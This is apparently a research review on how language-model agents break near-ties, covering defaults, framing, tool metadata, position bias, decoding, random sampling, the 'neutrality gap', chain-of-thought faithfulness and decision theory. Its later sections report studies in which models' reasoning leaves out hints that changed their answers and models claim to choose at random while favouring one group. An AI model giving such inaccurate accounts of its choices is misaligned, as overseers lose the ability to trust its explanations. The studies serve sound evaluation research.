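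| Instructive: "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

These figures are averages over all seven models and all the default values. The permissive sentence produced the weakest pull in both games. The instructive sentence raised the pull in the extraction game but lowered it in the contribution game, so presenting a default as the system's suggestion doesn't reliably strengthen its pull.

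Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than which model is choosing, which is true of Llama 3.3 but not of every model. In the contribution game, Llama 3.3's net pull fell from 0.97 with the neutral sentence to zero with the permissive one. Gemma 4 31B had a net pull of zero under all four wordings, and GPT-5.4 mini stayed between 0.55 and 0.66. A model's susceptibility in one game also didn't predict its susceptibility in the other. With the neutral sentence, GPT-5.4 had a net pull of 0.63 in the extraction game and 0.04 in the contribution game.

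Models and people differed less here than in the basket game. People in a matching extraction game took 14.4 tokens on average without a default. A default of 23 moved their average 63% of the way to 23, and it moved the models' average 59% of the way from their own no-default starting point. A default of 11 moved people's average 44% of the way to 11, but the models' average overshot it, moving 110% of the way.

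Defaults had less pull when the models could answer only 0, 15 or 30. The researchers suggest that there is a stronger case for each of three options than for each of 31. Some of the difference may be arithmetic, because net pull can't exceed 1 minus the probability that the model already gave the default value. If a model spread its choices evenly, the highest possible net pull would be 0.97 with 31 options but only 0.67 with three. The same limit affects another of their results, because a model's favourite value already has a higher probability and so has less room to gain. With the neutral sentence in the extraction game, defaults had an average net pull of 0.25 when they matched the favourite and 0.58 when they differed from it.

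These figures all describe immediate answers, because the researchers switched reasoning off in the GPT models and told every model to return only its choice. GPT-5's behaviour in the basket game suggests that agents might follow the same defaults less if they reason first. The method needs access to a model's probabilities, so the researchers could not include Claude or Gemini.

### Is the agent just taking advice?

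An agent, like a person, may reasonably treat a default as advice from whoever set it, so a high acceptance rate alone does not show that the agent is choosing badly.

Montero-Porras and colleagues included a default of 26 tokens to address this. That is far above both the level that is best for the group and the selfish equilibrium. If all four players took 26, each would lose about 8 points. The researchers call the value indefensible and argue that a model could choose it only because it was the default.

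That goes too far. By the game's formula, a selfish player earns most by taking 46 tokens minus half of what the other three take together. Taking 26 is therefore the best choice if the others take 40 in total, or about 13 each, which is close to what people took without a default. But this reason for choosing 26 is the same whichever sentence follows the number, so it can't explain why the wording changed the models' choices:

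| Probability of choosing 26 | Neutral | Explicit | Permissive | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 88% | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 90% | 99% | no usable result | no usable result |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 33% | 86% | 71% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62% | 99% | 49% | 100% |

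The neutral and explicit sentences give an agent the same information. Both say that somebody filled in a value and that the agent may choose another, but not who filled it in or why. Yet changing "pre-selected" to "pre-filled", with a slightly different reminder, roughly tripled the probability of 26 for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.5. If these models were treating the default as evidence, that change should have made little difference. A model could reasonably give more weight to the instructive sentence, because it names a source and makes a recommendation.

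The permissive sentence was not a reliable safeguard here. It made GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano more likely to choose 26 than the neutral sentence did. Across the six models with results for all four wordings, the average probability of choosing 26 was 41% with the neutral sentence and 45% with the permissive one. Montero-Porras and colleagues, however, report that the permissive sentence had the weakest pull at every default in the extraction game, including 26. Their result at 26 may be due to the permissive average leaving out GPT-5.4 mini, which chose 26 with a probability of 90% under the neutral wording.

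One model did behave as the advice explanation predicts. With the neutral sentence, Llama 3.3 chose a default of 18 with a probability of 99% but almost never chose a default of 26, as if it kept a default only when the number made sense. GPT-5.1 did the reverse with the permissive sentence, choosing a default of 26 with a probability of 97% and a default of 18 with a probability of 22%. It is hard to think of information the defaults could convey that would justify this difference.

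Obedience is another possible explanation. The line "Your extraction this round: 26." can be read as a decision somebody has already made, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as one. A default that appeared only in a form field might have less effect.

### Saying "no" to opposite questions

Wording can sway a model even when there is no default. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and a representative American sample of 285 people answered 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine set a person's own interest against that of a group.

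In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. They also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should I report my employer?" and "Should I keep quiet?", which leaves the user with no advice. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people's answers varied somewhat with the wording but had no consistent lean towards "yes" or "no". A second study with 474 people and reworded dilemmas found the same contrast, as did a third with everyday conflicts from Reddit. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung, Maier and Lieder named GPT-4o as an exception to the lean towards "no".

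Only the second leaning, towards answering "no", is a framing effect, because the action the model recommends then depends on how the question is phrased. A model that recommends inaction under either phrasing has a preference about what to do, though perhaps a poor one.

The researchers' last study suggests that training is a source of both leanings. The leanings appeared in the version of Llama 3.1 that its developer had fine-tuned as a chatbot, but not in the version from before that fine-tuning. A third version, trained on data from psychology experiments, didn't have them either.

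Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured the yes–no leaning in ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma came in matched forms, some asking whether the model approved of a course of action and others whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when it has to say "yes" to do so, and p₋ the probability when it has to say "no". Then

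b = p₊ − p₋ and z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

where b is the pull of the wording and z is the model's underlying view. A model that endorses an action 10% of the time when that takes a "yes" and 80% of the time when it takes a "no" has b = −0.7 and z = −0.1. It is strongly drawn to the word "no" and has almost no view about the action.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had the largest pull, −0.91 toward "no" when "yes" came first. Huang also reversed the order of the two answers, which showed that −0.70 of this came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the second answer. Turning reasoning on removed most of the pull.

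GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, had a pull of only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary yes–no test. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and balanced both the letters and their order. With these changes, Luna had a pull of +0.42, tending to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. This pull may not have shown up in the first test because a pull towards the word "no" cancelled it out.

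As with position, these pulls were largest when a model was close to a tie. Huang identified these near-ties from separate ratings that involved no yes-or-no answer. When the models wrote their decision in their own words, 97.5% of the answers clearly took a side, and those answers agreed closely with the ratings. Most models therefore had a fairly stable view that the yes-or-no format obscured. Labels can have a similar effect. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

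### Tools that do the same job under different descriptions

Approving and opposing are simple opposites, so switching between them clearly leaves the question's content unchanged. In an agent's ordinary work, however, new wording often adds information. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) studies this in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A model sees a tool's name, the name of the server that provides it, a description, and the *parameters*, which are the fields the model has to fill in, but it doesn't see the tool's code.

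Developers describe the same job in many ways. Li and colleagues found 169 tools named "send_email" with 78 different sets of parameters. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, requests that any of the listed tools could carry out. In most comparisons, the tools differed in only one respect, and the researchers balanced the order of the tools. The models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum.

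Changes to a tool's parameters had the largest effects. Among effects distinguishable from zero, a typical parameter change altered the odds of choosing a tool by a factor of about 46, compared with about 4 for a change of server name. Tool names mattered so little that most models chose by position. When three tools for reporting a software problem differed only in their names, four of the five models called the first one in 79% to 96% of trials.

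Li and colleagues had models choose between two email tools, one of which called its address field "to". When the other tool called the field "recipient_id", the models chose that tool in only 1% to 10% of trials, compared with 35% to 51% when it used "receiver". This is probably because "recipient_id" suggests a code number, and the user had supplied an email address. When the researchers added the same explanation of the field to both tools, the preference for "to" fell from at least 90% to between 50% and 60%. This wasn't purely a framing effect, because the name mattered for what it implied about the tool, even though the implication was false.

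This method also applies to other wording changes that affect an agent's choice. An experimenter can state the relevant fact in both versions and see whether the difference disappears. If it does, the wording changed the choice by informing or misinforming the agent. If the difference remains, the frame itself is the more likely cause.

A comparison of two ordering tools comes closer to testing framing alone. One tool took a customer number, an item number and a quantity as three separate fields, while the other took the same three fields inside a single container. GPT-5.4 mini chose the separate fields in 97% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 76% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 44%. Explaining the fields had no consistent effect on these preferences. The experiment didn't test whether models make fewer mistakes with separate fields, which would be a practical reason to prefer them.

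Fuller descriptions generally made a tool more popular, which is reasonable if they help a model judge whether the tool fits. But when choosing among three email tools, Gemini 3.5 Flash favoured the one with the fuller description when the other two were brief, and the one with the brief description when the other two were fuller. Each description gave the same information in both cases, so the model seems to have responded partly to which tool stood out.

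A clear requirement from the user could override all of this. Li and colleagues gave one of two email tools an extra field for copying in a second person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose that tool about half the time and mostly called whichever tool came first. When the user asked for a copy, all five models chose the tool with the extra field every time, even when it came second. But when that tool also used the name "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials and otherwise called the tool that couldn't send the copy.

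## What inside the model settles the choice, and does the agent notice?

When a request gave no reason to prefer one email tool over another, most models called whichever tool the prompt listed first. They had no instruction to do this, so the tendency must come from the model or from the software that turns its scores into text. Researchers have found causes in both.

### Learned leanings towards certain labels

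In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave 20 models multiple-choice exam questions and moved the right answer to the same letter in every question. Llama 30B scored 53% with the answers in their original places, 68% when the right answer was always A, and 41% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the right answer was always C.

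The letter and the place normally go together, so the researchers separated them. They first shuffled the letters, so that the top option might carry the label C, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's leaning barely changed. They then removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen answer in full. Its success rate now depended much less on where the right answer stood, with the standard deviation across the four places falling from 5.5 percentage points to 1.0. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model gives some letters a higher probability than others before it takes the options into account. They write the probability of answering with letter d, when d labels option o, as

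P(d) ∝ P_prior(d) × P(o)

Here P_prior is the model's leaning towards the letter, and P(o) is how strongly it favours the option itself. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the leaning acts like the position bonus b in the near-tie formula. When two options are equally good, the prior alone determines the choice, so a model that always answers "A" isn't necessarily expressing indifference.

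The source of these leanings is unclear. Llama models of different sizes learned from the same data but had no consistent leaning in common, which suggests that the cause is not simply that some letters mark the right answer more often in the training data.

In several newer tests, order matters even without the influence of labels. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had a Qwen model choose among images for 300 prompts. With meaningless two-character codes in place of letters, the model still chose the first image in 51.8% of calls, against the 27.8% expected if it had no position preference. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models given up to 160 options mostly chose from early in the list, even when the researchers reversed the numbering. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) asked models to write exam questions instead of answering them. Llama models tended to put the right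 answer under A, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek models under B. Without letters, the preference for first place grew stronger, so in this task the labels had been weakening it.

On exam questions, these effects have become small in large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer from A to D and measured the gap between a model's best and worst scores. With worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 56.9 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt without examples reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap from 8.1 points to 1.5. The improvement was less reliable in other languages. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

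According to the study, models that reason at length are almost immune to position bias, but its questions all had right answers. Position matters little once a model can tell that one option is much better, so these results are weak evidence about how a model chooses between two equally good staplers.

### Unequal attention to different places in the text

Before a language model scores the next fragment, it passes the text through many layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* updates every fragment by mixing in information from other fragments, using weights that add up to one. In most language models, a fragment can draw only on itself and on earlier fragments. Because of this restriction, called the *causal mask*, the earlier a fragment appears, the more fragments it can influence.

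*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that stacking such layers favours early text. Suppose a text has three fragments, and each layer turns every fragment into an equal mixture of itself and the fragments before it. After one layer, the third fragment, from which the model predicts what comes next, is an equal mixture of all three. The second fragment is now half made up of the first, so when the next layer mixes the three again, the first fragment's share of the third increases. That share keeps growing with each layer and, in this simplified theory, approaches 100%.

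Real networks don't behave this way, partly because each layer adds its result to what was already there. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes this *residual connection* in the calculation. The connection keeps information in its original place and so favours recent text. The right-hand column below shows the result if each layer keeps half of the old content and takes the other half from attention.

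| Layers | Shares of fragments 1 / 2 / 3, attention alone | Shares with a residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 17% / 17% / 67% |
| 2 | 61% / 28% / 11% | 32% / 24% / 44% |
| 3 | 79% / 18% / 4% | 45% / 25% / 30% |

In the right-hand column, the middle fragment has the least influence after two or three layers. Many models also represent each fragment's position with a *position encoding* that gives nearby fragments more weight, which strengthens the influence of recent text. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with the measured influence of each position in 30 combinations of models and datasets. The average discrepancy was 0.09, versus 0.62 for the theory without residual connections.

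This could help explain why the shopping agents studied by Wadi and Ma were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of a page. It can't predict which stapler an agent will buy, because giving a listing's text more weight can also hurt the product, for example if the text includes a complaint about jamming. The listings also take up only a short stretch of a long prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle columns of the mock shop, which doesn't fit the pattern. The architecture probably gives a model a starting tendency that its training can strengthen or reverse.

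### How decoding turns a slight leaning into a fixed choice

Labels and attention affect the scores, but the software around the model still has to select a fragment. If it always picks the most likely one, a method called *greedy decoding*, even a 51–49 leaning produces the same choice every time.

Greedy decoding makes an agent choose consistently, but not necessarily for a good reason. Suppose one wording of the request gives the steel stapler a 51% probability and an equivalent wording gives it 49%. The table shows how often two runs would end in different purchases.

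| Temperature | Same wording | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| 0.01 | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |

When an agent has little or no preference, random sampling determines almost every choice at a temperature of 1. At 0, the choice depends on the wording of the prompt, so someone who tests only one wording will conclude that the agent has a firm preference.

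Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured this shift in models that judge which of two answers is better. They used 40 pairs of answers and 48 wordings, and showed each pair in both orders. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, the chance that two calls with the same prompt and order would disagree fell from 35% to under 1%, but their measure of how much the verdicts depended on wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. Gemma 4 31B changed in the same direction but by less, and both results held up on new pairs and wordings.

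Dependence on wording rose only about an eighth as much as disagreement between repeated calls fell. The two wordings in the table above lean in opposite directions, which makes the trade-off as severe as possible. In many of the real pairs, both wordings probably leaned the same way.

A single fragment of text can have larger consequences in an agent than in a chat. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives the same refund message in several runs. It may ask a question in one run and look up the account in another. The lookup adds new information to the next prompt, so the two runs can diverge further at every step. Fixing the random numbers makes the model's draws repeatable only if everything else stays the same, including the web pages and databases the agent reads.

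Users can't always choose how a model decodes. The software in *AgentFairBench* (2026) gave no access to the hosted models' temperature or random numbers. The models' repeated answers varied about as much as expected at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.9. If such a model makes the same choice every time, the gap between its scores for the options must be large, because greedy decoding can't be the reason.

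### Models choose badly at random

Language models asked to choose at random usually pick one option more often than the others. An agent told to pick a stapler at random, because its user doesn't mind which one it buys, may therefore not give each stapler an equal chance. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. It chose 7 in 97% of calls when the range was 1 to 10, and its simulated coin flips gave heads in 85%.

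These calls used a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature can't fix the problem, because the scores are too far apart. On some tasks, the top score exceeded the next by 14. To turn that gap into a 70–30 split, the temperature would have to be

14 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 17

and the highest setting available was 2.

GPT-4o could describe a distribution of answers that it failed to produce. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls, but when asked in a single call to state the probabilities, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, 52% of its separate answers would have needed to change to match the target, compared with 3% when it described the distribution.

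Training a model to follow instructions seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2 at successive stages of its training. The share of answers that would have to change was 24% before instruction training, then rose to 32%, 41% and 44% after each of the three stages that followed. Instruction training also raised the share in Qwen2.5, but extra training on computer code did not. The original models weren't good at random choice either.

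The relationship seems to reverse on questions with right answers. *RBCorr* (2026) found that larger and instruction-trained models generally spread their answers more evenly over the labels. Both results make sense if instruction training makes models more decisive. Decisiveness helps when a question has a right answer, but the model may settle just as decisively on an arbitrary option when there is none.

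Newer models have the same difficulty. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to guard four servers, A to D, by inspecting one at a time. They explained that each server should have an equal chance of inspection, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. In 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C 70% of the time, B 30%, and A or D almost never. An attacker who noticed this could choose D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the inspections were evenly distributed.

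The favourite can also depend on the order of the list. When asked to pick evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire", models tended to choose "up". When the list began with "up, down", they tended to choose "left" and "right", which were now in the middle. But strong models could convert a random number into the right kind of choice when the prompt supplied one, so their difficulty is in producing the randomness.

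The language of the prompt matters too. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 spread its choices of a whole number between −10 and 10 fairly evenly when prompted in English, but gave the same number every time in Chinese. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions and found that poor sampling carried over into practical work: when models wrote exam questions, they put the right answer in some positions more often than others, even when told to use all positions equally.

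### The neutrality gap

A tie-breaker can also come from an unrelated fact about the user. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that researchers use to simulate people in place of survey participants. In one example, a simulated user chooses between two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, one vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter. The prompt describes the user as either liking or avoiding risk. This description should affect a choice between a steady sales region and a variable one, but it has no obvious bearing on a phone case.

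The researchers tested each choice with three kinds of prompt. The first didn't mention colour. The second gave the user a preference, such as for muted finishes. The third described the user as neutral: "The user has no consistent leaning in color saturation." They then reversed the user's attitude to risk and checked whether the probability of choosing each case changed by more than 15 percentage points.

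Ren and colleagues ran this test in 477 artificial "worlds", each with a made-up rule for the user's values under which the first trait should have no effect on the unrelated choice. Some worlds used patience and sound effects instead of risk and colour. With a stated preference, the unrelated choice shifted in at most 3.6% of worlds for any of the five models. When the prompt described the user as neutral, it shifted in 37.7% to 76.3% of worlds, depending on the model. They call this difference the *neutrality gap*.

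When a choice shifted both with the neutral statement and with no statement, it moved in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases, so the shifts weren't random. The models apparently associate boldness with bright colours, and the neutral statement doesn't remove that association.

When asked what preference the prompt stated, the models usually answered correctly that it was neutral, so they had not generally misread it. In 515 of 800 comparisons on a separate set of questions, a model reported the neutral preference with at least 90% accuracy and still shifted its choice with the unrelated trait.

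This does no harm when the user is choosing a phone case, since someone with no colour preference is equally well served by tangerine and pewter. The test doesn't require an even split either. The harm comes when colour also affects a decision that matters. In another experiment, simulated users chose between a steadier and a more volatile investment fund. The prompt said that the user was neutral about colour and that the funds' brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, changing the user from cautious to bold raised the probability of choosing that fund by 95 percentage points. With the colours swapped, the increase was 69.5 points. Three of the five models produced most of this difference, and the other two showed little or none.

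### Blocking the attention behind the gap

The researchers then tested how the risk description affected the colour choice. It might have changed how the model represented the neutral statement, or the model might have used it directly when comparing the two cases. Blocking attention from the neutral statement to the risk description reduced the shift in only one of the five models. Blocking attention from the options and the final question to the risk description reduced it in all five, by 72% to 88%, and the models still reported neutrality correctly at least 97.7% of the time.

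A decision about risk needs the same attention, however. Attention runs through many parallel units called *heads*, and the researchers blocked those that contributed most to the shift:

| Share of heads blocked | Average shift in unrelated choices | Effect of risk attitude on decisions about risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 points | 100% of normal |
| 20% | 10 points | 52% |
| All | 7 points | 3% |

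If every head were blocked, cautious and bold users would get nearly the same advice about risk. No level of blocking removed the shift in all five models while preserving the intended effect.

A stated colour preference works differently. The researchers copied parts of the model's internal representation of "prefers muted colours" into runs with a neutral user. Copying the attention weights had little consistent effect, but copying the content that attention passes on removed 94.5% of the shift on average. A stated preference therefore leaves the model's attention to risk largely intact and gives it a strong reason to choose one case. On the colour questions, the pull of the risk description also shrank, from 3–10 units of log-odds to less than 1. The near-tie formula doesn't account for this reduction, because in that formula a strong preference outweighs the tie-breaker's pull without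 reducing it.

Changes to the prompt gave mixed results. When the two models tested were told to take the first option in a tie, the unrelated trait still affected their choices on 30% to 90% of the questions. Adding an explicit answer for indifference either left the shifts large or, in OLMo-2-32B, cut the intended effect of risk attitude to between 13% and 29% of normal. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters because the researchers needed access to the models' internal workings. Larger commercial models shifted when the prompt left the preference unstated, but the main comparison of neutral and stated preferences didn't include them.

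### Does a model notice that nothing settles the choice?

Those models could report neutrality because the prompt stated it. Usually an agent has to work out for itself that its information doesn't settle the choice. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B a person's ranking of some items and asked questions about it. A query is *determined* if its answer follows from the ranking and *undetermined* if it doesn't, in which case the right response is to point that out.

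Suppose a user ranks four office items, from best to worst, as stapler, scissors, tape and ruler. The ranking shows that they would prefer the stapler and scissors to the tape and ruler, because each item in the first bundle ranks above an item in the second. But it doesn't show whether they would prefer the stapler and ruler to the scissors and tape. The first bundle has both the best item and the worst, and a ranking doesn't show how much better one item is than the next.

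All four models answered determined comparisons of this kind correctly almost every time. On the undetermined ones, they nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle held only one item and the other held as many as 20 lower-ranked items. This is a possible rule, but a user who wants to equip an office would be unlikely to want an agent to follow it.

The models applied a rule without saying so in 70% to 100% of their responses, and presented it as an assumption in at most 17%. Counting those answers as correct made little difference to the scores. When the models could write programs, they built the same assumption into the code and never recognized when a comparison between bundles was undetermined.

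Models noticed a gap more easily when it was visible. When asked for the rank of an item that wasn't on the list, GPT-5.2 always answered that it was unknown, but Gemini 2.5 Pro often invented a rank. The bundle comparison has no visible gap, so the model has to infer that the ranking doesn't imply an answer. "Buy a good stapler" also looks complete, so an agent may not ask about the travel bag.

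### The mixed effect of offering "not enough information"

An obvious remedy is to include uncertainty as a possible answer. Hosseini and colleagues tried this with comparisons such as "a is preferred to b" and "b is preferred to c", which together imply that a is preferred to c. If no such chain connects two items, the comparisons don't determine which is preferred.

Without the option "there is not enough information to decide", Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never recognised that a pair was unconnected. It sometimes assumed that the user had made a typing error, or counted how many other items each item in the pair beat. With the option, it and the other three models answered nearly all of these queries correctly.

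But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose the option when an answer existed. On hard queries with a chain of nine items, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33%. It had found these chains without the option, so the option made it give up more readily as well as allowing it a new answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on the undetermined queries and stayed at 100% on the hard determined ones, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. A designer who measures only how often an agent admits uncertainty would miss this difference between the two models.

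The two kinds of query need to appear together for the same reason. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B recognised unconnected pairs well even without the extra option, but partly because they stopped searching too soon. They also declared some connected pairs incomparable.

### Do the stated reasons mention what moved the choice?

Developers often read an agent's explanation to find out why it made a choice. With a reasoning model, both the answer and the reasoning written before it might help. To test whether they do, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and look at cases where the hint changes the model's answer.

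*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) collected 10,506 such cases from open reasoning models:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A user who sees only the answer would therefore learn of the hint in about a third of cases, while one who also reads the reasoning would learn of it in 88%. The 88% figure is generous because the study looked for keywords, and a model can mention a professor's opinion without admitting to following it. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) uses a stricter test, counting a cue only if the model acknowledges using it to reach its answer.

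How often models mention a hint also depends on the model and the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) found large differences between families of reasoning models, but all of them mentioned hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* cites earlier evidence that models mention a direct suggestion more often than an answer placed in the question's metadata. A product's position on a page is less conspicuous than either, so these studies probably overstate how often an agent would give position as its reason.

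An explanation can leave out a cue and still be partly accurate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since the written steps may be the ones that produced the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests how this could happen. A hint might make certain sentences slightly more likely throughout the reasoning, each sensible in itself, until together they lead to a different answer. An agent might likewise dwell on the strengths of the first stapler it read about, much as people in the light-bulb experiment listed more points in favour of the bulb already installed. Its stated reasons would then be real, but they wouldn't show why it thought of those reasons and not others.

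Models' reasoning also omits influences when no hint has been planted. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used a model to suggest factors that might affect a decision, changed one factor at a time, and kept those that changed the decision without appearing in the reasoning. Across three decision tasks and seven models, these included gender and race, which earlier studies had identified, as well as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing. The same method could test the influence of position or a default without relying on the agent's own account.

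In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), models had to choose between two social groups, such as men and women, and some said they had chosen at random. The researchers measured how often those answers named the same group. Random answers would have scored 50%, and always picking the same position in the list would have scored 0%. Most scores were above 50%, so the models tended to favour one group while saying they had chosen at random.

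## Can it be reasonable to let a default or a coin decide?

A model that favours one option while saying it chose at random gives a false account of its choice. An agent that really tossed a coin, or openly kept the default, would not have that fault. Whether it would be choosing rationally is a question for decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

The standard theory assumes *completeness*, which means that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The economist Robert Aumann worked out a theory of utility without this assumption in 1962. According to Hill (2018), economists have dropped it because it describes people badly and because rationality doesn't seem to require it, and Aumann gave both reasons. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the standard theory, also had some doubts, remarking that allowing for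 incomplete preferences "may even in a way be more realistic" (quoted in Karni and Vierø 2021).

The small-improvement cases of Raz and Chang are the main argument that a rational agent can have gaps in its preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between a light stapler and a steel one, and still has none when the steel one is a dollar cheaper. No set of scores can represent these preferences. The light stapler would need the same score as the steel one at both prices. The steel stapler would then have the same score with and without the discount, yet the agent prefers it with the discount.

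An agent may pick an option without preferring it, as Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems*. This answers the objection that an agent always has to choose something, so its choices must reveal a ranking. A more serious objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences could harm itself over a series of choices. Whether it does depends on the rule it uses to choose when it has no preference.

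### Bewley's inertia rule

In *Knightian decision theory*, Bewley replaced completeness with *inertia*, the assumption that an agent leaves the status quo only for something it definitely prefers. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty without them. Bewley's agent may consider a range of probabilities, and it prefers one option to another only if that option has the higher expected value for every probability in the range.

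Suppose a steel stapler is worth 10 to a user who staples thick reports and 4 to one who doesn't, while a light stapler is worth 6 to either. The agent thinks the chance that its user staples thick reports is between 20% and 60%. The steel stapler's expected value then lies between 5.2 and 7.6, so neither stapler is better across the whole range. The agent keeps whichever one is already in the basket.

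This default effect involves no error, because the agent's values and beliefs are the same in both cases. Its size can be measured by how much the alternative must improve before the agent switches. The steel stapler must improve by more than 0.8 to replace the light one, and the light one by more than 1.6 to replace the steel one. Inertia can also produce a position effect. An agent that reads down a list and keeps its current favourite until it finds something definitely better will favour early listings.

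Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, uses incomplete preferences to explain why people hold on to what they have. Behavioural economists usually assume that owning a thing changes a person's preferences, as in the reference-point account of defaults. Mandler objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several agents, so nobody can say whether a decision left the person better off. If the person's preferences are incomplete but fixed, we can still say so whenever the person prefers one outcome to the other.

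None of this shows that the default effects found in language models are reasonable. Under Bewley's rule, only the content of the default should matter, but some of the models that Montero-Porras and colleagues tested also responded strongly to small changes in the sentence describing it.

The rule also leaves many choices open. Bewley concedes that it doesn't predict decisions, because it only narrows the options to those that are better than the status quo and no worse than any other option. An agent with an empty basket and eight staplers to choose from may find several that are better than buying nothing. Thornley makes the related criticism that some sets of options have no obvious status quo.

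### Two swaps that end in a loss

Let A+ be the steel stapler for $11, A the same stapler for $12, and B the light one. The agent prefers A+ to A, and B is incomparable with both. The agent starts with A+. The shop offers to swap A+ for B, and later to swap B for A. An agent that lets the frame decide each time, for example by taking whichever option the page lists first, may accept both offers. It then has the same stapler it started with but has paid a dollar more.

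A coin doesn't prevent this. An agent that tosses one at each offer keeps A+ half the time, ends with B a quarter of the time and A a quarter of the time. If the shop keeps offering free swaps from steel to light and one-dollar swaps from light to steel, the agent will lose about $25 over 100 offers.

Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) proves in general that systematically randomising between incomparable options can lead to a *money pump*, a chain of decisions that steadily loses money, but randomising between options the agent considers equally good loses no money. In the stapler example, if the two staplers were exactly equal at $11, an extra dollar would make the steel one worse than the light one, so the agent would refuse the second swap.

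Danan concludes that an agent should deliberately select one of the incomparable options instead of tossing a coin. But its selections have to be consistent, because an agent that deliberately selects B over A+ and then A over B loses the same dollar.

Bewley's rule avoids the loss because the agent never gives up A+ for B. More generally, an inertial agent with transitive preferences (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z) can't end up with anything worse than an option it has held or refused. Each swap it accepts is an improvement, so its final option can't be worse than one it held earlier. Nor can it be worse than an option y that the agent refused when it held x, because y would then also have been better than x, and the agent would have accepted y.

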